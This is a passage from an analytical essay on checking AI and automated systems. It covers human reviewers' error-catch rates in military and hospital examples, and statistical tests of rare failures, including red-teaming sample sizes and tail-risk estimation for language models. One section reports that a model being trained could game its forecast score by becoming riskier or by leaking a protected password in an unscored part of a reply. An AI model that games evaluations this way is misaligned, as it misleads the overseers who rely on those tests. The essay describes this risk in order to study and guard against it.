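The Knight Capital case also shows that catching an error late can reduce the harm. If the firm lost money at a steady rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. A missile can't be recalled after launch, so a reviewer has to catch the mistake beforehand.

### What the check costs

A reviewer takes time and sometimes blocks a correct action. Let *k* be the share of correct actions that the reviewer blocks, *v* the value of a correct action, *C* the harm from a severe error, and *d* the average cost of the delay and the reviewer's time. The check is worth having if:

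*p* × *c* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *k* × *v* + *d*

In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, the system at its best threshold stops 138 threats and hits five friends, and hitting a friend is as bad as missing five threats. Suppose a reviewer has to approve every shot and catches 80% of the mistaken ones. That saves four friends, which is worth as much as stopping 20 threats. But if the reviewer also blocks 10% of the correct shots, 14 threats get through, and if the delay lets 5% of the other 124 escape, that is another six, so the check achieves nothing overall. If the reviewer blocked only 5% of the correct shots, the check would be worth about as much as stopping six more threats.

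People may block more correct actions once they learn that friendly soldiers can look unusual. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) had volunteers play an infantry soldier in a computer simulation and varied how reliably uniforms, equipment and behaviour separated friends from enemies. When friends had ambiguous features, the volunteers became much more reluctant to fire. This changed the share of enemies they shot but not the share of friends.

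### Misuse and disuse

Misuse means following an automated aid when it is wrong, and disuse means ignoring it when it is right. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) measured both. In the study, 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

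The rate of misuse was 0.27 and the rate of disuse was 0.13. These figures probably mean that students went along with the aid on 27% of the slides where it was wrong, and went against it on 13% of the slides where it was right. They can't be shares of all the slides, because the three aids were wrong on only about 25% of slides on average. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

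On that reading, the students corrected 73% of the aid's errors, but their answers may still not have been more accurate than the aid's. The table applies the two average rates to 10,000 slides, though the real rates may have differed between the three groups.

| Aid's reliability | Errors by the aid alone | Aid's errors that remain | Correct advice rejected | Total errors with a person deciding |
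|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 270 | 1,170 | 1,440 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 675 | 975 | 1,650 |
| 60% | 4,000 | 1,080 | 780 | 1,860 |

With the 90% aid, the person removes 730 errors and adds 1,170. At these rates, a human check reduces total errors only if the aid is right less than about 85% of the time. The check can still be worthwhile for a more accurate aid if the errors it removes are much worse than the ones it adds. For an aid that is right 99.9% of the time, the removed errors would have to be about 180 times as bad as the added ones.

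The students were looking for hidden soldiers, not telling friends from enemies, and nobody died if they were wrong, so their 73% is a poor estimate of *c* for a missile crew or a hospital. The experiment is more useful as a reason to measure both kinds of mistake.

A reviewer who wrongly rejects a system's output (disuse) can cause a catastrophe if they can order an action as well as veto one. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

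To include such cases, let *e* be the rate at which reviewers turn a correct decision into a severe error. The total rate of severe errors is then *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. If *p* and *e* are both one in 10,000 and *c* is 90%, the total is about 1.1 in 10,000, slightly worse than with no reviewer. If reviewers could only veto attacks, they could not start a mistaken one, but a mistaken veto could still let a real threat through.

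### Checking in the dark, and with old information

A reviewer can correct a system's mistake only with evidence that the mistake hasn't affected. Kogler (2003) tested this with live ammunition in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a Virginia Tech thesis published by the Army Research Laboratory. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Friendly targets wore standard army camouflage and enemy targets wore a tiger-stripe pattern. The soldiers used three pairs of goggles, which let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

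In some rounds the rifle had a simulated identification aid. The soldier pressed a switch and heard either "friend" three times or "unknown". The 100% reliable version identified every friend. The 60% version identified three friends out of five and gave "unknown" for the other two, as it did for every enemy. Kogler told the soldiers which version they had. Each soldier completed nine rounds, one for each combination of goggles and aid (including no aid). Each round had ten enemies and five friends.

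With no aid and the darkest goggles, the soldiers shot at 68% of the friends. With the perfect aid, they shot at none of the 180 friends they saw across all three lighting conditions. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that the true rate was zero, because even with a rate of 1%, they would have shot at none of the 180 about one time in six.

The 60% aid was most dangerous in the dark. The soldiers reported relying more on their eyes in good light and more on the aid in the dark. Kogler concluded that in the dark they had shot friends because the aid's answer was "unknown". Shooting at "unknown" targets was not unreasonable, since ten of the 12 in each round were enemies. A soldier who shot at every "unknown" would have hit 40% of the friends, a smaller share than the soldiers hit in the dark with no aid. But in the dark the soldiers had almost no way to catch the aid's mistakes.

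The aid didn't noticeably slow the soldiers down. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but they then decided faster, so the average time to the first shot was 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 without it. They failed to fire at about one enemy in ten with or without the aid. A real aid that is slower or harder to use could delay soldiers much more, or lead them to fail to fire at many more enemies.

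In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) asked 24 volunteers, mostly staff and students, to guard a simulated checkpoint and shoot only enemies. The volunteers worked with no aid, with an identify-friend-foe (IFF) light on the rifle, and with a handheld map that showed where friendly soldiers were. With either aid, they shot a larger share of the enemies and a smaller share of the friendly soldiers than with no aid. Results with the two aids did not differ significantly.

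In a second experiment, another 24 volunteers used the map, but its positions were ten seconds old in two of the four rounds. The delay significantly increased the share of friends they shot, and warning them about it didn't help. The warned round always came after the unwarned one, so some volunteers may have kept an earlier habit. But their performance recovered when the map returned to live positions, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the result.

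### Telling people how reliable the system is

Warnings can help if people can act on them. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) describes an experiment in which 24 participants used a simulated identification aid whose reliability varied. The half who were told how reliable it was adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than the others.

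This result may differ from the map experiment's because the warning was easier to act on. People who know how often "unknown" means a friend can demand more evidence before firing, but knowing that a map is ten seconds old still leaves them guessing where each soldier has gone since.

How a system displays its reliability also affects how much people rely on it. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that participants relied on an aid more appropriately when the display combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability instead of showing them separately. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to excessive reliance even among trained pilots.

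A system can also influence a reviewer without recommending anything. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave 28 soldiers a detector that highlighted people in a virtual scene. It was more likely to highlight enemies in some rounds and friends in others. The detector helped the soldiers find and identify targets. Its bias also changed how ready they were to call a highlighted person hostile, though by less than the odds justified. A test of *c* should therefore include everything the system displays.

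### What went wrong with the Patriot crews

The Army had assumed that Patriot's operators would compensate for the system's known errors in classifying aircraft and missiles. Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption before the 2003 war, so the Army was relying on a value of *c* that it had never measured.

Patriot's operators had once controlled it directly, but over about 25 years engineers gradually automated more of the work, until the operators mostly supervised the software and did the tasks it couldn't handle. Designers had paid little explicit attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or what training the operators would need.

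The operators also had little reason to expect a mistake, because neither their training nor their written procedures covered the known misclassification problem. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made the crews more confident in the system, and the organisation encouraged "trusting the system without question".

Crews trained mostly through drills. They became good at familiar sequences and passed evaluations that tested those sequences, but they had little practice judging confusing situations. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in important positions. Its own investigators concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

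Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who largely did what the Army had taught them to do. If the Army wanted them to overrule the software, it needed to tell them when the software tended to fail, give them other evidence, and let them practise rejecting its output. In the Tornado case, the operators had less than ten seconds to decide whether to overrule it.

The problems continued after the war. The Army tried new software and a larger command post meant to give the people making firing decisions a better picture of the battle. Crews completed the scheduled training for the trial but didn't reach its performance goals, and simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent". An Army evaluation concluded that the new system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Yet the request to release the software mostly left these problems out.

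Hawley's explanation comes from documents, interviews and observations of training, so it can't show how many mistakes a better-trained crew would have caught. It is also about conventional automation, but the same failure can happen with modern AI whenever a developer lists "human review" as a safeguard without checking what the reviewers can do.

### When there isn't time for a check

There is a good argument for letting a system act alone when attacks come too fast or in too great a number for people to review each one. Suppose 12 missiles arrive at once, the crew has 30 seconds to respond, and each review takes ten seconds. The crew can review three. If the system has to wait for approval, the other nine get through. If it fires unless someone objects, it can engage all 12, but nobody has checked nine of the decisions.

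The catch rate has to include those unreviewed decisions. If the crew catches 90% of the mistakes it examines but examines only a quarter of the decisions, it catches 22.5% overall. More crews would help only if they could share the work without confusing one another. For attacks like this, the organisation may have to accept a low *c* and make the system itself safer. The Defense Science Board recognised this when it accepted a largely automatic design for heavy missile attacks.

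That argument is much weaker when there are few threats and many friendly aircraft, as over Iraq in 2003, although even there a crew could have only seconds to make a decision. The useful measure is the time available for each decision, because the average workload can be low even when some deadlines are short. A later section covers when to change the operating mode.

AI can create a similar shortage of time even when nobody is under attack. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using an AI system called Maven that helps to find targets, performed comparably to a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the smaller group handled as many targets in the same time, each person dealt with 100 times as many. The comparison doesn't include how many wrong targets either group caught.

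### Newer experiments with AI advice

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about how soldiers treat advice they believe comes from AI. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice and could change their answer.

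The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They also decided at random whether the advice was right. This let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice's quality, but it means participants weren't checking the work of a real AI model.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of 1,592 trials, which seem to include trials where the advice was right. If about half of the advice was wrong, people followed wrong advice roughly 18% of the time they received it. That figure still omits some missed errors, because it leaves out people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them.

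The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, in 6.5% of cases compared with 11.6%. They also paid more attention to the description of the adviser, switching 8.5% of the time when it was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets used advice more carefully.

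Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public was right 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by accepting advice. An organisation that wants better reviewers may therefore gain more by teaching them the task than by warning them about AI.

Watching reviewers use the system is a better test than asking them how much they trust it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 military aviators on a simulator that required them to do several tasks at once. Automation that was 70% or 90% reliable could take over parts of the work. The aviators' stated trust didn't predict how much they used it. They were more likely to accept its prompts when their mental workload was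 higher, which is when they have the least attention to spare for checking.

With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. The study used simple automation, and Kahn's participants received prepared advice, so neither experiment measured how well people catch the mistakes of a current language model, which can give a long and convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

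### Why very rare errors are the hardest to catch

If an error occurs in one of every 100,000 recommendations, a reviewer who handles 200 a day will see it about once every 500 working days, or roughly every two years. By then the reviewer has approved tens of thousands of correct recommendations and had almost no practice at recognising a wrong one.

People can also become less careful after a system has performed well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people followed wrong advice more often when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues add that AI errors now often look plausible. These findings suggest that rare errors are hard to notice, but they don't show how often people would catch an error that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

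Even a perfectly attentive reviewer has a reason to object less often when errors are rare. The reviewer faces the same problem as the system in the previous section, and needs stronger evidence before objecting if almost every recommendation is right. Suppose that the reviewer's d' for telling wrong recommendations from right ones is 3, and that letting an error through is ten times as bad as blocking a correct action. A reviewer who sets the best threshold for each error rate will catch these shares:

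| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the system improves from one error in ten to one in 100, the share of errors the reviewer misses rises from 6% to 23%. The error rate after review therefore falls by a factor of only 2.7, although the system makes a tenth as many errors. A developer who measures *c* with an early, unreliable model can't assume *c* will stay the same after an upgrade.

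If the error is severe enough, the reviewer should keep objecting even when errors are rare. When a missed error is 10,000 times as bad as a blocked action and one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer using the best threshold for objecting catches 93% of errors but also blocks about 700 correct actions for every error caught. Reviewers may find it hard to keep this up for years, especially if managers judge them by how quickly they approve cases.

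### Measuring the catch rate

The most direct way to measure *c* is to plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers stop. Suppose a hospital has 50 pharmacists who each check 200 AI dose recommendations a day. If the hospital replaces one of those 10,000 recommendations with a dangerous one each day, it will have planted 300 errors after 300 days. If the pharmacists catch 270, *c* is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 93%. If they caught 45 of only 50 planted errors, the interval would be 78% to 97%, so they could be missing anywhere from 3% to 22% of errors.

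A planted error must never reach a patient. Whatever the pharmacist decides, the software should then intercept the error and restore the correct recommendation. An air-defence unit would have to use a simulator, because nobody should put false targets in front of a crew with live missiles.

The rate of planted errors should be as close as possible to the real one. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 recommendations, even one planted error a day in this hospital makes such mistakes about ten times more common. This may make the pharmacists more alert, in which case the measured *c* will be too high for a hospital that doesn't plant errors. The hospital can keep planting errors permanently, so that the pharmacists always work under the conditions in which *c* was measured. Or it can test several rates. If the pharmacists catch 90% of planted errors at one in 1,000 and 75% at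 one in 10,000, the hospital should assume they would catch less than 75% at one in 100,000.

The planted errors should resemble the system's own mistakes. Patriot's testers knew that it could misclassify aircraft, so they could have put those misclassifications into crew exercises. But reviewers also need to face mistakes that nobody has warned them about. The Defense Science Board recommended Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises", and the same kind of exercise can also measure *c*, as long as the crews don't learn the answers beforehand.

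The time pressure should also be realistic. The hospital should plant errors during busy periods and at the end of night shifts, and a Patriot crew should have the same ten seconds it would have in combat. If a reviewer hasn't decided by the deadline, the test should do whatever the real system would do. If the real system would carry out the error, it counts as missed, even if the reviewer would have noticed it a minute later.

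The people in the test should have the same training and experience as those who will do the job. Hawley argues that poorly prepared crews make test results invalid, and that questionnaires can't make up for this because operators unfamiliar with a new system don't know what they are missing. Testing only the best crew would overstate how many errors the check catches. The hospital should include new staff and report how much results differ between people, since an average of 90% could include one pharmacist who catches only half the errors.

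Testers should use the same exercise to measure the check's drawbacks: how many correct recommendations the reviewers block, how long each decision takes, and whether reviewers introduce severe errors of their own. They should also give some reviewers the same cases without the AI's recommendation. If those reviewers notice a dangerous dose that the others approve, the recommendation is making the error harder to catch.

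## Testing whether the error is rare enough

When a developer claims that a system makes at most one severe error in a million uses, the best available evidence is usually a test in which no severe errors happened. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials, whether they were independent, and how closely they resembled real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes severe errors at a rate of *p* per trial. The chance that *n* independent trials produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when:

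*np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

A system with an error rate above 3/*n* would make at least one error in more than 95% of tests of *n* trials. So after *n* clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without an error, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. With a thousand error-free trials, they can only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below three in 1,000.

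A system that just meets the limit, with a true error rate of exactly one in a million, has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without an error. Even a system ten times safer than required will fail about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow for bad luck by accepting one error in 4.7 million trials, or two in 6.3 million, but they should choose the rule before they start. If they extend the test only when the system fails, they give a dangerous system extra chances to pass. If the developer changes the model to fix an error, testers should restart the count unless they have good reason to think the earlier trials still apply.

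Independence is also hard to achieve. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur corrects for this with a standard formula from survey research. If each template yields *m* prompts and the correlation between their results is ρ, then *n* prompts are equivalent to roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, three million prompts are equivalent to about 880,000 independent ones, so a test with no errors puts the rate below 3.4 in a million instead of one in a million.

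Counting errors per prompt can also hide the error rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model says that four of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and Kaur points out that the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

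### How many trials the break-even rate requires

If nobody would make the error without the system, a clean test has to put 3/*n* below the break-even error rate, *v*/*C* (the value of one use divided by the harm from one severe error). The testing burden is therefore:

*n* ≥ 3*C*/*v*

If the drone is worth $5 more per delivery than a van and a death is valued at $10 million, the formula requires six million deliveries without a death. In general, *n* × *v* must be at least 3*C*, so the test must include enough uses to produce three times the value that one severe error destroys. This is hardest to achieve for systems that provide a small convenience and can kill someone. Their developers may be able to collect enough trials only through live use.

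If people already make the same error at a rate of *q*, the number of error-free trials required falls to 3 / (*q* + *v*/*C*). Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a driverless car with no other advantage would need to drive 300 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

Human review also reduces the number of trials needed. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the severe errors and introduce none of their own, the system alone needs only 3*C*(1 − *c*)/*v* clean trials. With a break-even rate of one in a million and a catch rate of 90%, that is 300,000 trials instead of three million. But the 300 planted errors in the hospital example only narrowed the catch rate to a range of about 86% to 93%, and at 86% the system would need 420,000 trials. It would need even more if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are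 rarer.

Sometimes the amount of testing required is feasible. If each Patriot interception in 2003 saved one life, the break-even rate was about 15 shoot-downs per 100,000 friendly flights. Simulating 20,000 friendly flights without a shoot-down could have confirmed that the system's rate was no higher than that. The Army's bigger failure was not acting on misclassifications its tests had already found.

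### What a clean red-team result can prove

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a model is safe. The calculation compares two possibilities: an unsafe model that produces harm at a rate of *p* per prompt, and a safe one that produces it at half that rate. After *n* clean prompts, the odds that the model is the unsafe one are multiplied by:

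[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*/2)

How small this factor has to be depends on the stakes and the evaluator's prior belief. Let *K* be how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and let *O* be the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. Deployment is the better choice once the odds have fallen to 1/*K*. The factor multiplies the prior odds, so it has to be at most 1/(*K* × *O*).

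In Kaur's main example, a regulator thinks an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds, so the factor has to be 1/100. The table compares the resulting sample sizes with those from two simpler calculations.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean prompts needed if the safe model has half that rate | If the safe model never causes harm | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
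| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 | 29,956 |

Kaur's figures are twice those in the middle column because a clean result from an unsafe model is less surprising when the safe model would also cause some harm. The rule of three gives lower figures than the middle column, mainly because it allows a 5% chance of a clean result from the unsafe model rather than 1%.

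The number of prompts needed depends far more on the harm rate than on the stakes. It would rise a hundredfold if the harm were 100 times rarer, but only double if the regulator thought an unsafe deployment was 10,000 times as bad as a delay. Prior beliefs also matter less than the harm rate. In the first row, a regulator who was 90% sure beforehand that the model was safe would need 478 prompts instead of 915.

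The formula can be used even when neither rate is acceptable. If the break-even rate is one in a million, 915 clean prompts are good evidence for a harm rate of one in 200 over one in 100, but both rates are thousands of times too high. The higher rate should therefore be no more than the break-even rate. If the unsafe rate is one in a million and the safe rate is half that, the regulator would need about 9.2 million clean prompts.

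Public test sets are much smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result puts the harm rate below about one in 700. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds that the harm rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by only 23%. The same set is quite informative about more common harms. If the harm rate is either one in 100, which would be unsafe, or one in 200, a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14. Exactly one harmful output would still divide those odds by about seven, because an unsafe model would be expected to produce about five.

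Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Each failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and three failures divide them by 729, more than the regulator required. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, even five failures divide the odds by only about eight. These rates are invented, and to measure real ones, testers would have to run the same campaign against a model they know to be unsafe and one they have good reason to think is safe.

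Each campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends hundreds of prompts, because each prompt builds on the results of the last. A campaign tests whether a determined attacker can make the model do something dangerous, so it doesn't give the rate needed for the break-even calculation, which is how often the model would do it in ordinary use.

### Extrapolating from the worst observed scores

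A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. A prompt that leads to a harmful response 1% of the time will usually look safe in a single trial, but someone who knew about the 1% would treat it as a warning. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has four steps:

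1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability *s* of the harmful response. Testers can sample many responses or, if they are looking for one specific sentence, calculate the probability that the model assigns to it.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *s*). On this scale, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.
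3. Fit a line to the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

On such a line, −ln *s* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose it halves, starting from 10. The worst prompt would then be expected to have these probabilities:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt leads to harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% |
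| 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 29% |

A test with 1,000 prompts would cover only the first two rows, where the highest figure is 0.7%. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is 29%, so a developer who ran only the smaller test might underestimate the risk.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from an alternative method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Some of the misses were large enough to bring the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 50.

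The forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight far beyond the range tested and the test includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures in use. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is unusually dangerous. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these, while a million uses will include about 100. If the test misses them, the line will describe only ordinary prompts, and the forecast could be far too low.

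This can happen with real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to user messages marked as toxic to forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 language models they tried. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60.

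How far the forecast extends also matters. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 prompts to 100,000. A developer with 1,000 test prompts and a billion expected uses would have to forecast across six.

### Sampling risky inputs more heavily

Testers can also make failures common enough to observe, then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in real use, and let *Q*(*x*) be its probability in the test. Each failure counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) failures, so the estimated failure rate is:

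(1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over all the failures

Suppose one prescription in 100,000 involves a rare combination of drugs that might confuse a hospital's dosing assistant. Testers run 10,000 cases, half with that combination, and the assistant fails in 50 of the unusual ones. Each failure gets a weight of (1/100,000) / (1/2), or 1/50,000. The estimated rate is 50 × (1/50,000) / 10,000, which is one in ten million. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million cases to find one such failure.

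That estimate depends on how well the testers identified the risky cases. The 5,000 ordinary cases produced no failures, but by the rule of three this only puts the failure rate for such cases below six in 10,000. If ordinary prescriptions contain a second dangerous combination that nobody thought of, the true rate could be thousands of times the estimate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that rely on a model's internal activity. They estimated how often three small language models would predict a particular next word or word fragment when given random text of a certain type. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They then chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.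 The two importance-sampling methods did best, and every method did better than ordinary sampling. Both importance-sampling methods looked for inputs likely to produce the target output by using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each part of the input would affect the output.

A retest makes that ranking less certain. Many of the original estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero, while the main method based on internal activity tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves towards the failure through a series of less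 extreme internal states, had less bias, but its errors varied more from one output to another. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the method that overestimated scored best. That penalty is usually right for a severe error, although the overestimates will also block some safe systems.

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it. They sampled responses from this version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a harmful-response probability of around one in 10,000.

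Their experiments also show that one response per prompt is weak evidence of safety. When they sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and took its single most likely response to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Rewording a request without any intent to trick the model could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another. The method also depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original, and on an automated judge correctly recognising harmful responses.

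### Estimating from the model's internals

Both approaches have trouble with failures that the testers' inputs don't come close to triggering. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such a failure from the model's structure, without first finding an input that causes it. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for any test to measure.

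The weak point is the independence assumption. If the 20 features always became active together, the true probability would be one in 100. Testers can't solve this by carefully modelling the network one layer at a time. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second calculates it again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that can't follow the function treats the answers as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

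Wu and Hilton's main internal method relies on a milder version of this assumption. It divides the internal activity from each sample into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The two parts are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. Parulekar and Liu identify this remaining dependence as a source of the method's overestimates.

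The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights. They tracked the approximate distribution of activity through each layer, including some of the ways it departs from a bell curve. For a given amount of computing, the estimation error was sometimes over 100 times smaller than with ordinary sampling, and the advantage grew as the event became rarer. Training shapes a network's weights to produce particular behaviour, so treating their effects as random is much riskier in a trained network. I doubt a developer could base a deployment decision on these methods yet.

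### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training tasks at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. Each time, they use the line from Jones and colleagues' method to forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, measure how wrong the forecast was, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate.

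A model could make its forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out their safeguards in one experiment, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main version therefore excludes any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a task's risk score.

In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model hadn't seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training greatly reduced the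 highest probability of a leak. On the toxic user messages, a version of the method that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

This approach needs training tasks that include the rare kinds of failure the model will face in use. If an attack is missing from both the training tasks and the test, nothing teaches the model to make its response to that attack predictable. The model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, in a part that isn't scored. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained model leaked it in none. If those replies were independent, the rule of three would put the new leak rate below about one in 2,700. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters,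 so it is unclear how well the method would work on the strongest current systems.

### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three applies only to the kinds of case in the test. Suppose a system passes three million clean trials, but one real case in 10,000 is of a kind the test left out, and the system fails on a tenth of those. Its failure rate in use is at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

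A realistic test can give very different results from real use. One example, which involves human crews rather than AI, is the US Army's National Training Center, where visiting units fight mock battles against a resident opposing force. Guns fire laser pulses along with blanks, and sensors on vehicles and soldiers record the hits. Using a RAND study of 83 of these battles, the Office of Technology Assessment found that friendly direct fire caused at least 1% of the visiting units' vehicle losses. In the Gulf War, friendly fire caused 77% of vehicle losses.

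The Office of Technology Assessment suggests two reasons for the low figure. Lasers may not penetrate dust that a real shell would pass through, and friendly fire is more likely in dusty conditions, so the sensors may have missed a larger share of friendly fire than of enemy fire. The opposing force also trains on the same ground all year and is very good, so it destroys many of the visitors' vehicles, which makes friendly fire a small share of the total.

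The second reason could explain a large part of the difference even if crews fired on friends just as often. The enemy destroys 99 vehicles for each one lost to friendly fire when friendly fire's share of losses is 1%, but only about 0.3 when the share is 77%.

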